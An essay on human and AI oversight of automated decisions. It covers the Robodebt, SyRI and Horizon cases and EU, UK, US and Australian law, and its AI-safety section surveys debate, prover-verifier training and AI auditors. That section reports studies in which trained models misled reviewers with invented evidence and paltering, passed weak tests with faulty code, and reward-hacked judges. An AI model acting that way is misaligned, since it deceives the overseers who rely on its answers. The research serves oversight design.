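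Many laws now call for human oversight of automated decisions without evidence that people can provide it. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people generally cannot do the job these policies give them. The policies then make faulty systems look legitimate, and agencies can blame front-line staff for the results. Green would require an agency to show that its proposed oversight works before adopting a system, and to let the public examine the evidence. An agency could collect suitable evidence by planting errors in a trial, before the system decides any real cases, to see whether reviewers catch them.

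### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

Developers commonly train language models to produce answers that people rate highly. If people rate some wrong answers highly, a model can learn to produce more of them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested models before and after this kind of training. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a computer program.

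Training the models raised reviewers' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness. In one version of the reading task, reviewers accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% afterwards. The trained models selected or invented evidence for wrong answers. They also wrote faulty programs that passed the few simple tests reviewers tend to run. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead anyone. A technique that detects deliberately planted deception almost perfectly did no better than chance on these models.

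This change lowers *r* in the sampling formula from 59% to 35%. Reviewers would then need to read about 860 files instead of 510 to find a fault that is still present in 1% of cases.

The models in that study were small and are now old, but *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern. After a model was trained on human feedback, more than 80% of its responses received the top rating. In a test about selling products, it also used more of all four kinds of misleading language measured. One was paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A reviewer who checks each sentence of a letter against the file would miss paltering. An agency should therefore not use applicants' complaints or reviewers' approval to train the model that writes its letters.

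### AI tools for courts, legislators and the public

AI can also help the people who oversee an agency. Caputo proposes several tools for public comment on new rules. One would explain the proposed rule in plain language, with links to the evidence behind each statement. Another would help a commenter set out how the rule affects her, what she disputes and what evidence she has. A third would group comments by issue, so officials could answer a list of objections instead of 700,000 letters. Officials could count form letters as a sign of public feeling without treating each as separate evidence.

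Legislators' staff could query the record behind a rule directly, asking, for example, how the agency's conclusion would change if it placed a different value on saving a life or gave more weight to harm in the distant future. This is probably the most useful of Caputo's tools for keeping an institution steerable, because it helps non-experts find the value choices in a technical analysis. Judges could use similar tools to find the assumptions an agency's conclusion depends on.

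These tools depend on the record containing the important assumptions and on the software describing them fairly. An agency that runs the software could emphasise a rule's benefits and describe the alternatives badly. Caputo would require the agency to present credible alternatives with their strongest supporting arguments, and have an independent body check samples of the software's answers. Legislators would be safer still with a tool from their own research service. Caputo also expects companies and campaigners to flood agencies with AI-written comments, and suggests checking that each comment comes from a real person.

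### Debate between AI models

In AI safety research, "scalable oversight" means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. One method is debate, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker model judges between them. Its proponents hope that pointing out a flaw is easier than hiding it.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an encouraging theoretical result on how little a judge may need to read. One debater writes down the result of every step in a calculation. The other points to a single step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation with a million steps, the judge has to read about 23 bits, roughly three letters of text.

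That result assumes a precisely defined question and a judge who checks the disputed step correctly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that research on scalable oversight generally assumes somebody can certify an answer as correct. But many real tasks have subjective or vague goals, as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out, so they still need human judgment. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) adds that a person told what to check may still misjudge it. Debaters could isolate a dispute about whether a care diary shows 31 hours, but they could not reduce the question of whether a child is safe at home to one step that a judge can mark right or wrong.

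#### Experiments with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. They chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, before and after reading arguments from AI models. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a significant change.

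The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy. An agency that wants several reviewers on a hard case should therefore collect their independent votes before they talk to each other.

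#### Experiments with AI judges

Weaker AI judges gained less consistently from debate. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although chance could explain the fall. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest a possible reason for such differences. They tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming and logic problems, and adding an AI critic helped the judge in three pairs. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked much less once it could summarise the critic's opinion.

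Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but an agency could test for both conditions before buying such a system. It might also save money by stopping after one critique, which achieved nearly all of the benefit.

Debate may be more valuable while developers are training a model. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems by rewarding it for satisfying a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, and its accuracy eventually fell. With a critic arguing against it, accuracy peaked about two points higher and stayed there. But this worked only when the researchers limited the length of the critic's arguments, for example to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic learned to win nearly every debate by writing more.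 The limit also prevented it from making more complicated points, which could be a serious handicap in a dispute about policy.

### Training models to give checkable answers

Developers can also train a model to produce arguments that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems:

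1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The larger model also learns to write incorrect solutions that fool the verifier.
4. The researchers repeat the process, so the verifier learns from increasingly subtle errors.

During training, people with limited time became better at judging the solutions that the larger model wrote to be helpful but worse at judging those it wrote to deceive, so the same training also makes the model better at deceiving them. A model that Kirchner and colleagues trained only to be correct solved about 80% of the problems, against 60% for the one trained to write checkable solutions. They call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

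In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoid most of this loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and a "translator" rewrites the solution to make it easier to check. Accuracy was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained to do both. They used small models and did not test whether people found the results easier to check.

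Both methods need a supply of problems with known answers, which a benefits agency has for arithmetic but not for whether someone can sustain regular work. Neither method ensures that the stated reasons are the ones that led to the decision. Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it reaches the same final answer as the original solution, even if the argument is different. This is harmless in mathematics, because a proof is valid however anyone found it. In a benefits decision, though, a translator that turned a refusal based on a postcode into a checkable argument about hours of care would produce a post hoc rationale.

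### Certifying a result without understanding it

Mathematics shows what the best possible checking can achieve. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

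A person who read one line per second for 1,600 hours a year would need about three years to finish the proof. People can know that the Riemann hypothesis is true without reading it, as long as they confirm that the file states the hypothesis correctly and that the checking software works. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that computer checks confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November. The shorter version leaves people much less to read, but it does not make the theorem any more certain. Certification establishes that a conclusion follows from its premises, but someone who understands the proof can also say why the conclusion follows and what would change if the premises did.

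An agency can certify some of its work in this way. If a rule requires 35 hours of care, software can prove that the agency's program refuses everyone with fewer recorded hours and never uses a postcode. That proof would cover all 30 million decisions, so reviewers would not need to sample them for those faults.

Most policy decisions do not allow this, because people have not agreed on the starting points or cannot state them exactly. No formal definition captures every way someone might be unable to sustain regular work. A proof checker cannot determine whether a surgeon examined the applicant carefully, or whether on-call hours at night ought to count as care. Legislators could make certification possible by writing a precise definition, but the computer would then certify that the agency had followed it even if the definition excluded people the benefit was meant to help.

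Certification would also not be enough to steer an institution. Suppose a computer proved that a pass mark of 50 minimises the total harm from wrongful payments and wrongful refusals. The proof would depend on how many wrongful payments the agency considered as bad as one wrongful refusal. Voters who could not follow the proof could still argue about that number if the agency published it, but not if they knew only that the pass mark was "provably optimal".

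### When AI reviews AI

AI auditors could remove the shortage of reading time. Caputo points out that an AI auditor could examine every case instead of a sample, and that the alternative is often no review at all. If an AI auditor read all 3 million decisions and flagged 2%, people would have 60,000 cases to read, a year's work for about 19 reviewers.

But the agency would then depend on the auditor's ability to recognise faults. An auditor that shares a blind spot with the decision-making system will miss every case the blind spot affects. This is most likely when both use the same underlying model. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of identical AI judges, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. In seven-judge panels of different models, the pattern reversed. AI reviewers can also defer to other sources much as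 people do. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports that how far an AI system deferred to false findings depended on their supposed source.

An agency can reduce these risks by using an auditor from a different supplier and hiding the first system's reasons until the auditor has reached its own view. People should also read a random sample of the cases that the auditor did not flag. If a fault remains in 1% of those cases and reviewers would recognise it, a sample of 299 gives them a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty case.

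Caputo argues that this oversight is worthwhile only if its cost grows more slowly than the complexity of what the agency does. If audit costs rise in proportion to that complexity, his proposal will only add another layer of procedure. Sampling meets this condition when the agency makes more decisions of the same kind, but it may fail when the agency adds new benefits, models and exceptions, since each may need its own sample and planted errors.

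AI review can also hide a value choice in the auditor's instructions, because someone has to tell the auditor what counts as a fault. An auditor told to flag departures from past decisions will miss slow drift like the disability agency's and flag the first generous decision. The agency should therefore publish the auditor's instructions and give reasons for them, as it would for a change to the pass mark.

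## Linking reasons to the power to change decisions

By the end of May 2017, members of an Australian tribunal had ruled about 29 times that the government was using an unsound method to calculate welfare debts. The government kept using it for another two and a half years. A reason can expose a fault, but the fault remains unless someone who knows about it can make the institution act.

### From a bad reason to a correction

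Suppose a law centre discovers that a disability agency refuses people for gaps in their treatment, even if they spent the gap on a hospital waiting list. To get this changed, somebody needs standing, the legal right to object. A court, tribunal or similar forum has to hear the objection and be able to bind the agency with an order. The agency then has to change its rule as well as the applicant's file, and somebody outside the agency has to check that it did.

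| Step | Who has to act | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standing | The person affected, or an organisation acting for many people | She does not know that software flagged her, or her loss is too small to justify a lawsuit. |
| Forum | A tribunal, court, ombudsman or legislative committee | It never sees the important documents, or it assumes that the computer is right. |
| Binding order | The same forum, if the law gives it the power | An ombudsman can only recommend, or a tribunal sends the case back to the same software. |
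| Change to the system | The agency's managers and engineers, and often a supplier | The agency corrects one file and keeps the rule. |
| Check | An auditor, or the forum at a later hearing | The agency certifies its own compliance, or brings the rule back under another name. |

If each of the five steps works 80% of the time, independently of the others, a bad reason leads to a confirmed correction only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If one of the steps works only 10% of the time, the figure falls to 4%, and better explanations would raise it very little.

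Often there is no obvious forum for complaints. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights warns that the law is patchy and that no single body co-ordinates regulation, so some people harmed by AI will be unable to get redress.

### Robodebt: 29 rulings that changed nothing

Australian welfare benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government looked for overpayments through a scheme that became known as Robodebt. It spread people's earnings from tax records evenly over a longer period and compared the result with what they had reported at the time.

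A woman might earn A$13,000 from July to December, lose her job, and claim benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income for those 13 fortnights. If her employer had recorded the job as lasting all year, the software would spread her earnings evenly over the year, at A$500 a fortnight, and calculate that she had failed to declare A$6,500 while on benefits.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the department first wrote to people that the tax office's figures differed from their own, and that it would rely on the tax figures unless they confirmed or updated their income by a deadline. Many struggled to find payslips from years earlier. A second letter told people how much they owed and how to ask for a review.

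Australian law requires a debt notice to explain briefly how the debt arose, but the department met this duty to give reasons badly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, found in 2017 that the early letters were unclear and lacked a phone number for the team responsible, according to The Mandarin's *Centrelink's debt recovery system*. The department should also have explained the averaging, because people who did not know about it could not easily see why the debt was wrong.

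But clearer letters would not have been enough. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (2017) credits the department with improving the system during the investigation and attributes many of its problems to poor planning and testing. Fixing those problems would not have given the debts a legal basis.

#### How the warnings failed

Some people did work out what was wrong and won at the tribunal, but each ruling dealt with only one person's debt. The department neither appealed the rulings nor applied them to everyone else. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* explains that an appeal would have made the cases public. By accepting each defeat, the department therefore also avoided bad publicity.

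The manager of the department's appeals branch later told a public inquiry that 400 people could not read all 13,000 tribunal decisions a year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). That is about 33 decisions per person a year. The staff had other work, but somebody needed to notice when tribunal rulings repeatedly rejected the same calculation.

Officials were also warned from inside the government in 2014, when lawyers at the department responsible for welfare policy advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way income was assessed would not change. These findings come from the report of the public inquiry, a Royal Commission, which is quoted at length in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt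 settlement)* (2026). A trial run had suggested that about 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a campaign group's selection from the same report.

The Ombudsman might have stopped the scheme in 2017, but the Royal Commission found that officials had concealed the 2014 legal advice from his office and misled it about how they had dealt with the lawyers' concerns. Even a thorough investigator can miss the decisive document when he depends on the agency to provide it. The Royal Commission's preface, paraphrased in the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), calls it disheartening that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and other checks failed to hinder the scheme.

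#### What stopped it

Two court cases ended the scheme. Lawyers filed a class action on 19 November 2019, and on 27 November the government conceded in a separate test case that a debt calculated by averaging was invalid. By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The objection to averaging was essentially the one that tribunal members had accepted years before. This time it was before a court whose ruling would be public and set a precedent, and the class action threatened to cost the government a great deal of money. The reasons were good enough to win the argument, but the government acted on them only when litigation forced it to.

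Even the compensation depended on getting documents out of the government. In 2021 the court approved a settlement of A$112 million. The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, and they supported allegations that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or were recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In June 2026 the court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million.

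### SyRI: a court that counted secrecy against the state

A court found that SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system, breached the right to private life. SyRI let public bodies combine up to 17 categories of data, including tax, work and housing records. A secret model gave points for indicators of fraud, and officials could investigate people whose total passed a cut-off. They could keep a report on someone for two years, and no law required them to tell that person.

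In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), The Hague District Court ruled on a model it could not see. The state's lawyers called it a simple decision tree, but would not disclose the indicators even to the court, because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges accepted that there was a pressing need to fight fraud, but found that nobody could check whether SyRI was inaccurate or discriminatory, and that the law had no other safeguards to make up for this. They therefore ruled that the provisions authorising SyRI had no binding effect, even though they had not found that it was inaccurate or discriminatory.

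No statute gave flagged people a right to reasons. The judges relied on the right to private life, which they interpreted using the transparency principle in data protection law. Missing reasons did more to produce the correction here than in the other two cases, because the judges held the state's secrecy against it. If the claimants had needed to prove that the model was biased, they would probably have lost, since only the state had the evidence.

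The claimants also needed to be organisations. Two private individuals joined the lawsuit, but the judges declared their claims inadmissible and ruled on the claims brought by civil liberties and privacy groups. A person who does not know that a system has flagged her cannot object, so a duty to give reasons should let organisations sue on her behalf.

The judges refused to order the state to disclose its risk models, so the public did not learn from the case whom SyRI had selected or why. They also ruled only on the law as it stood. The government did not appeal, but in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on sharing data between public bodies, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI". Somebody has to check whether a successor like this has the safeguards that SyRI lacked.

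### Horizon: courts that trusted the computer

Horizon was the accounting software used in British post offices, many of them run by self-employed subpostmasters. Its faults could make money appear to be missing. More than 900 subpostmasters were wrongfully prosecuted between 1999 and 2015, according to BCS (2025), the professional body for computing. In the first volume of its final report, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that in each of these cases the Post Office or another prosecutor asserted or implied that Horizon's data was "wholly reliable".

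On paper, these defendants had far better protection than the people in the other two cases. They knew the accusation and could answer it before an independent court whose verdict was binding. The stated reason was also specific, a shortfall of a certain amount in the accounts. But English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the evidence of faults, and a subpostmaster who could not explain the shortfall looked guilty.

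Prosecutors had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, later concluded that some senior people had known the original version of Horizon could make errors, and that the Post Office had "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" (RTÉ's *UK Post Office bosses 'maintained fiction' Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*).

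Reporters had exposed the problem in 2009, but prosecutions continued until 2015, according to Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026*. By suing together with outside funding, 555 claimants could afford expert witnesses, and in December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so. But most convictions still stood at the start of 2024. That January, a television drama made the scandal a national issue, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon IT scandal inquiry*. Public anger led Parliament to quash hundreds of convictions by statute in May.

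The presumption that computers are reliable lasted much longer than the prosecutions. The Ministry of Justice did not ask for evidence on it until 2025. Abolishing it completely would be expensive, because prosecutors might then need an expert witness for every speeding camera. A more practical rule would make any institution that relies on software disclose its error logs and audit results, and prove that the software was reliable if the accused gives a plausible reason to doubt it.

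None of the three institutions corrected itself because it had to write down a reason. These cases are not a fair sample, because agencies that notice a bad reason and quietly fix it do not face public inquiries, and neither do those whose faults nobody has found. Still, the cases suggest that a duty to give reasons needs to be backed by claimants who can act together, a forum that can make binding orders, and a rule that an institution loses the case if it cannot explain its decision.

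### What changes when AI runs the institution

All three corrections relied on people who could carry them out. The Robodebt refunds required a large programme to identify the invalid debts. The new settlement allows up to A$60 million for administration, or about A$517 for each of the roughly 116,000 people who had registered. The court expects the last individual claims to be paid in July 2028, almost nine years after the scheme ended.

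An agency that has replaced its examiners with AI may not have anyone who can correct its old decisions. It could ask an AI system to do this, but a system with the same fault would repeat the mistakes. The agency would also lose an important source of warnings. Frontline staff told managers that Robodebt was producing false debts, and one told a journalist that officers were not allowed to check the results against evidence people had already provided. Managers ignored these warnings, so having staff does not guarantee that mistakes will be corrected. But without staff, the journalist would have had much less to report.

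Returning to human decisions also becomes harder every year. An agency that decides 3 million claims a year would need 3,750 examiners if each claim took a person two hours, and few governments would keep that many in reserve. A judge who knows that switching off the software would stop everyone's payments will hesitate to order it, even when there are excellent reasons to do so.

The forum may depend on AI too. If a tribunal reads only a language model's summaries, and that model tends to miss the same things as the agency's model, both could miss the waiting list that explains an applicant's gap in treatment, and the tribunal would find the refusal reasonable. This would repeat the central mistake of the Horizon trials, in which the courts presumed the computer was right. The tribunal's model, like an AI auditor, should come from a different supplier than the agency's. The tribunal should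 also decide a random share of its cases from the original documents and publish how often the two methods give different results.

AI could also repair the step that failed in Robodebt. A language model could read 13,000 tribunal decisions in a day and group those that reject the same calculation. The department could then no longer claim it had too much to read, but it could still ignore the result. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that officials identify significant rulings and report them to senior staff, and that the new tribunal publish important ones. The law should go further and require an agency to either appeal such a ruling or apply it to every similar case within a fixed period, perhaps 60 days.

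### Keeping people who can take over

An agency does not need enough staff to replace its software completely. If it keeps 200 examiners who each work 1,600 hours a year, they can decide 160,000 claims a year, or about 5% of the total. In a three-month suspension, they could decide 40,000 of the 750,000 claims that would arrive. That would be far too few if the whole system were off, but enough if only refusals for gaps in treatment were suspect and the software would have made 30,000 of them in that time.

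Engineers therefore need to build the system so that the agency can switch off one ground for refusal without stopping the others. At €60,000 each, the 200 examiners would cost €12 million a year, or €4 per claim. They would need regular practice, which they could get by deciding a random sample of claims without seeing the software's answer. Auditors could use the same sample to look for faults. The agency also needs its own engineers who can change the software, and a contract that allows them to.

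A fallback procedure that nobody has tried may not work. Once a year, without warning the agency, an auditor could switch off one part of the system for two weeks and measure the backlog, the errors and how long staff took to find the records they needed. The agency would have to publish the results and fix any problems before the next test. An agency should also be able to go back to an earlier version of the software, which is quicker and cheaper. Doing so would not have helped with Robodebt, which relied on averaging from the start.

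### Who can suspend a system

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, but did not recommend giving it the power to stop them. An auditor that can only report is in much the same position as the Ombudsman was in 2017.

The power to suspend should belong to somebody who does not benefit from the system's savings. A tribunal or independent auditor could be allowed to suspend one function for up to 90 days if five rulings have rejected the same ground and the agency has neither appealed nor changed it. The same power could apply if the agency cannot show the auditor how it reaches a type of decision. A court would have to approve any extension, and the agency could ask for an urgent hearing to contest the suspension.

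Mistaken suspensions would cost money, but probably less than people fear if the suspended function collects money rather than pays it out. Robodebt collected about A$14 million a month on average. A six-month pause would have delayed roughly A$87 million, which the government could still have collected later if the debts had been valid. The two settlements come to as much as A$660.5 million, on top of the refunds.

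Suspending payments is different, because people could go hungry during a legal dispute. An agency should therefore decide in advance what happens when each function stops. For example, existing claimants might keep their payments, while new applicants receive a provisional amount until an examiner reaches their file.

A small suspension can happen automatically, without an auditor. The Royal Commission recommended that the welfare agency stop collecting a debt while someone is disputing it, unless a law expressly allows otherwise. Pausing collection gives the agency a motive to answer objections quickly. But it does not help people who pay because they assume the government must be right, so it cannot replace the power to suspend a whole function.

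### Expiry dates

An automated system normally continues until somebody stops it. Its legal authority could instead expire after three years unless the legislature votes to renew it, and an update large enough to count as a material change could bring that vote forward. Supporters would then have to justify keeping the system, and critics would no longer have to prove that it should end.

Renewals can become a formality. Robodebt at first covered three past tax years, and the government extended it to two more in 2015 and another three in the 2016–17 financial year. Each extension was a chance to ask whether the debts were lawful. By the end of 2016 the scheme was also facing heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

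For a renewal vote to be meaningful, the law should specify what legislators receive before they vote. The agency would have to disclose every tribunal ruling against the system, all legal advice on whether it is lawful, and the results of tests with planted errors. The Royal Commission similarly recommended that new proposals go to ministers with any advice on whether they required a change in the law. Under that rule, Cabinet would have seen the 2014 advice in 2015.

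An expiry date for software is also credible only if the agency can work without it. People have influence over an institution partly because it needs them, and once an agency can no longer work without its software, legislators will renew the software whatever the evidence against it. The agency should therefore have to pass its fallback test shortly before each vote, so that legislators know they can refuse to renew the software.

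## Checking current AI law against the task

The main laws on automated decisions in Europe, Britain, the United States and Australia each meet some of the six conditions, but none meets all six. Most let a person learn something about a decision that affected her, and a few let a regulator demand an explanation of a whole system. None requires an institution to account for how much of its judgment it has handed over to AI.

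### Data protection law in the EU

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations from letting software alone make decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can usually give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15 entitles them to information about the logic involved, which the Court of Justice interprets as the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

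These rights mostly apply only when no human is involved, so companies might avoid them by having one company produce a score and another make the decision. A bank refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it gave only a general outline, citing trade secrecy and arguing that its customers made the decisions. But a bank that buys a score cannot explain how the agency produced it. In December 2023 the Court of Justice closed this gap by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. In this case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

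The ruling leaves open how much reliance on a score counts as drawing strongly on it. A lender that follows the score in 98% of cases clearly does so, but one whose staff reach their own view and depart from the score in a third of cases probably does not. Regulators can distinguish these lenders by asking how often staff overrule the score.

Article 22 has not changed since the GDPR took effect in 2018, but it may soon. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The proposal would let a company automate a decision even if a human could have made it. The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that national governments had agreed a negotiating position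 on the wider package on 21 October 2026. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

#### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking these rules. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator, which worked on the case with the Dutch, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. No human took part in these decisions, and blocked drivers could not earn anything through Uber. The Dutch authority found that this went on from 2018 to 2022 and that Uber had also told drivers too little about it, according to PPC Land's report on the authority's statement.

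Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also said that its policies now include human review and that software alone no longer removes drivers permanently (DutchNews.nl, 2026). This shows a weakness in Article 22. If a person approves each removal, Uber can argue that the article no longer applies, but drivers gain little unless that person really examines their cases. The Dutch authority's 2025 draft guidance addresses this by requiring reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to do so when necessary.

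The drivers also waited six years for a decision, which Uber is now contesting, after a French human rights group complained on their behalf in 2020. Drivers who sued got a result sooner. In 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay drivers €584,000 over its lack of transparency about automated dismissals, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

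### Consumer credit

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess whether a consumer can repay a loan, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. She can also give her own view and have the lender review its decision. These rights apply even when the assessment is only partly automated, so a lender cannot avoid them by having an employee approve the result.

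But the directive protects only consumers. The plumber who wanted €12,000 to replace her van was borrowing for her business, so she would have to rely on the GDPR. If her limited company had applied for the loan instead, she could not normally use the GDPR either, because it protects people, not companies.

### The AI Act and its delays

The EU's AI Act of 2024 imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Three articles deal with human control:

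- **Article 14** requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop them.
- **Article 26** requires organisations that use these systems to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell people when they use an Annex III system to help decide about them.
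- **Article 27** requires public bodies, lenders and some insurers to assess how an Annex III system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it, and to notify the regulator of the results.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by 16 months to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and by a year to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. When the duties apply, they will mostly not cover systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

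Suppose the disability agency and the plumber's bank both installed their software in 2025. The agency would have until 2030 to comply. The bank might never have to, because it could argue that routine retraining is not a significant change in design, even if its pass mark changed a lot over time.

#### Is the right to an explanation in force?

Article 86 of the Act entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that seriously affect someone and are based on the output of an Annex III system, even when a human made the final choice. In that respect it is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. It excludes systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply.

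The 2026 regulation did not delay Article 86. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the postponed high-risk rules are all in Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The right has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable.

Article 86 may still be hard to use. The rule that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed, so a bank could argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk yet. A borrower could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. The bank's stronger argument is the exemption for older systems, which seems to remove nearly every system now in use from the Act's high-risk rules, perhaps including Article 86. Until a court settles this, a refused borrower should rely on the GDPR or consumer credit law if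 she can.

Enforcement is also uncertain. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching certain duties, including those in Article 26 but not those in Articles 27 or 86. Member states must set their own penalties for breaches of those two articles. Anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach, even if it did not affect them, so a law centre could complain about thousands of letters at once. But many countries were slow to appoint authorities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists five member states that had formally notified the Commission of a contact point, and three more whose notifications depended on a final national decision.

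#### A regulator that can order explanations

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest power to demand reasons for a whole system. Under the new Article 75a, it can order a company to explain its AI system, give access to it and preserve data. It can also question employees during inspections and bring in independent auditors. A company that obstructs an investigation can face daily penalties.

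This is close to the system-level legibility that a safeguard against gradual disempowerment needs. But the power applies mainly to AI in the largest online platforms and to AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer or corporate group. The Office may use what it learns only to enforce the Act. It could find that a company had broken a rule about human oversight, but it could not use this power to question whether public bodies should depend on that company at all.

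### Laws outside the EU

Businesses must comply with California's new rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027 if they use software to replace, or substantially replace, human judgment in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, work or healthcare. A business must notify people in advance and, if they ask, explain the software's logic and how the business used the output to decide about them. People can generally opt out, although the business can often offer an appeal to a human instead. Human involvement counts under the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This definition makes rubber-stamping harder, but the rules cover only businesses, so a state benefits agency would not have to follow them.

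Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it and then amended it. The amended version gives customers refused by a bank the right to see and correct their data, starting on 1 January 2027.

In Australia, government agencies and larger businesses will have to disclose some automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026. A policy must describe the kinds of significant decisions that a computer program makes or substantially helps to make, and the kinds of personal information the program uses. Under this duty, the department behind Robodebt would have had to disclose that a program used tax and benefit records to calculate debts, but not that the program averaged people's income, which made the debts unlawful.

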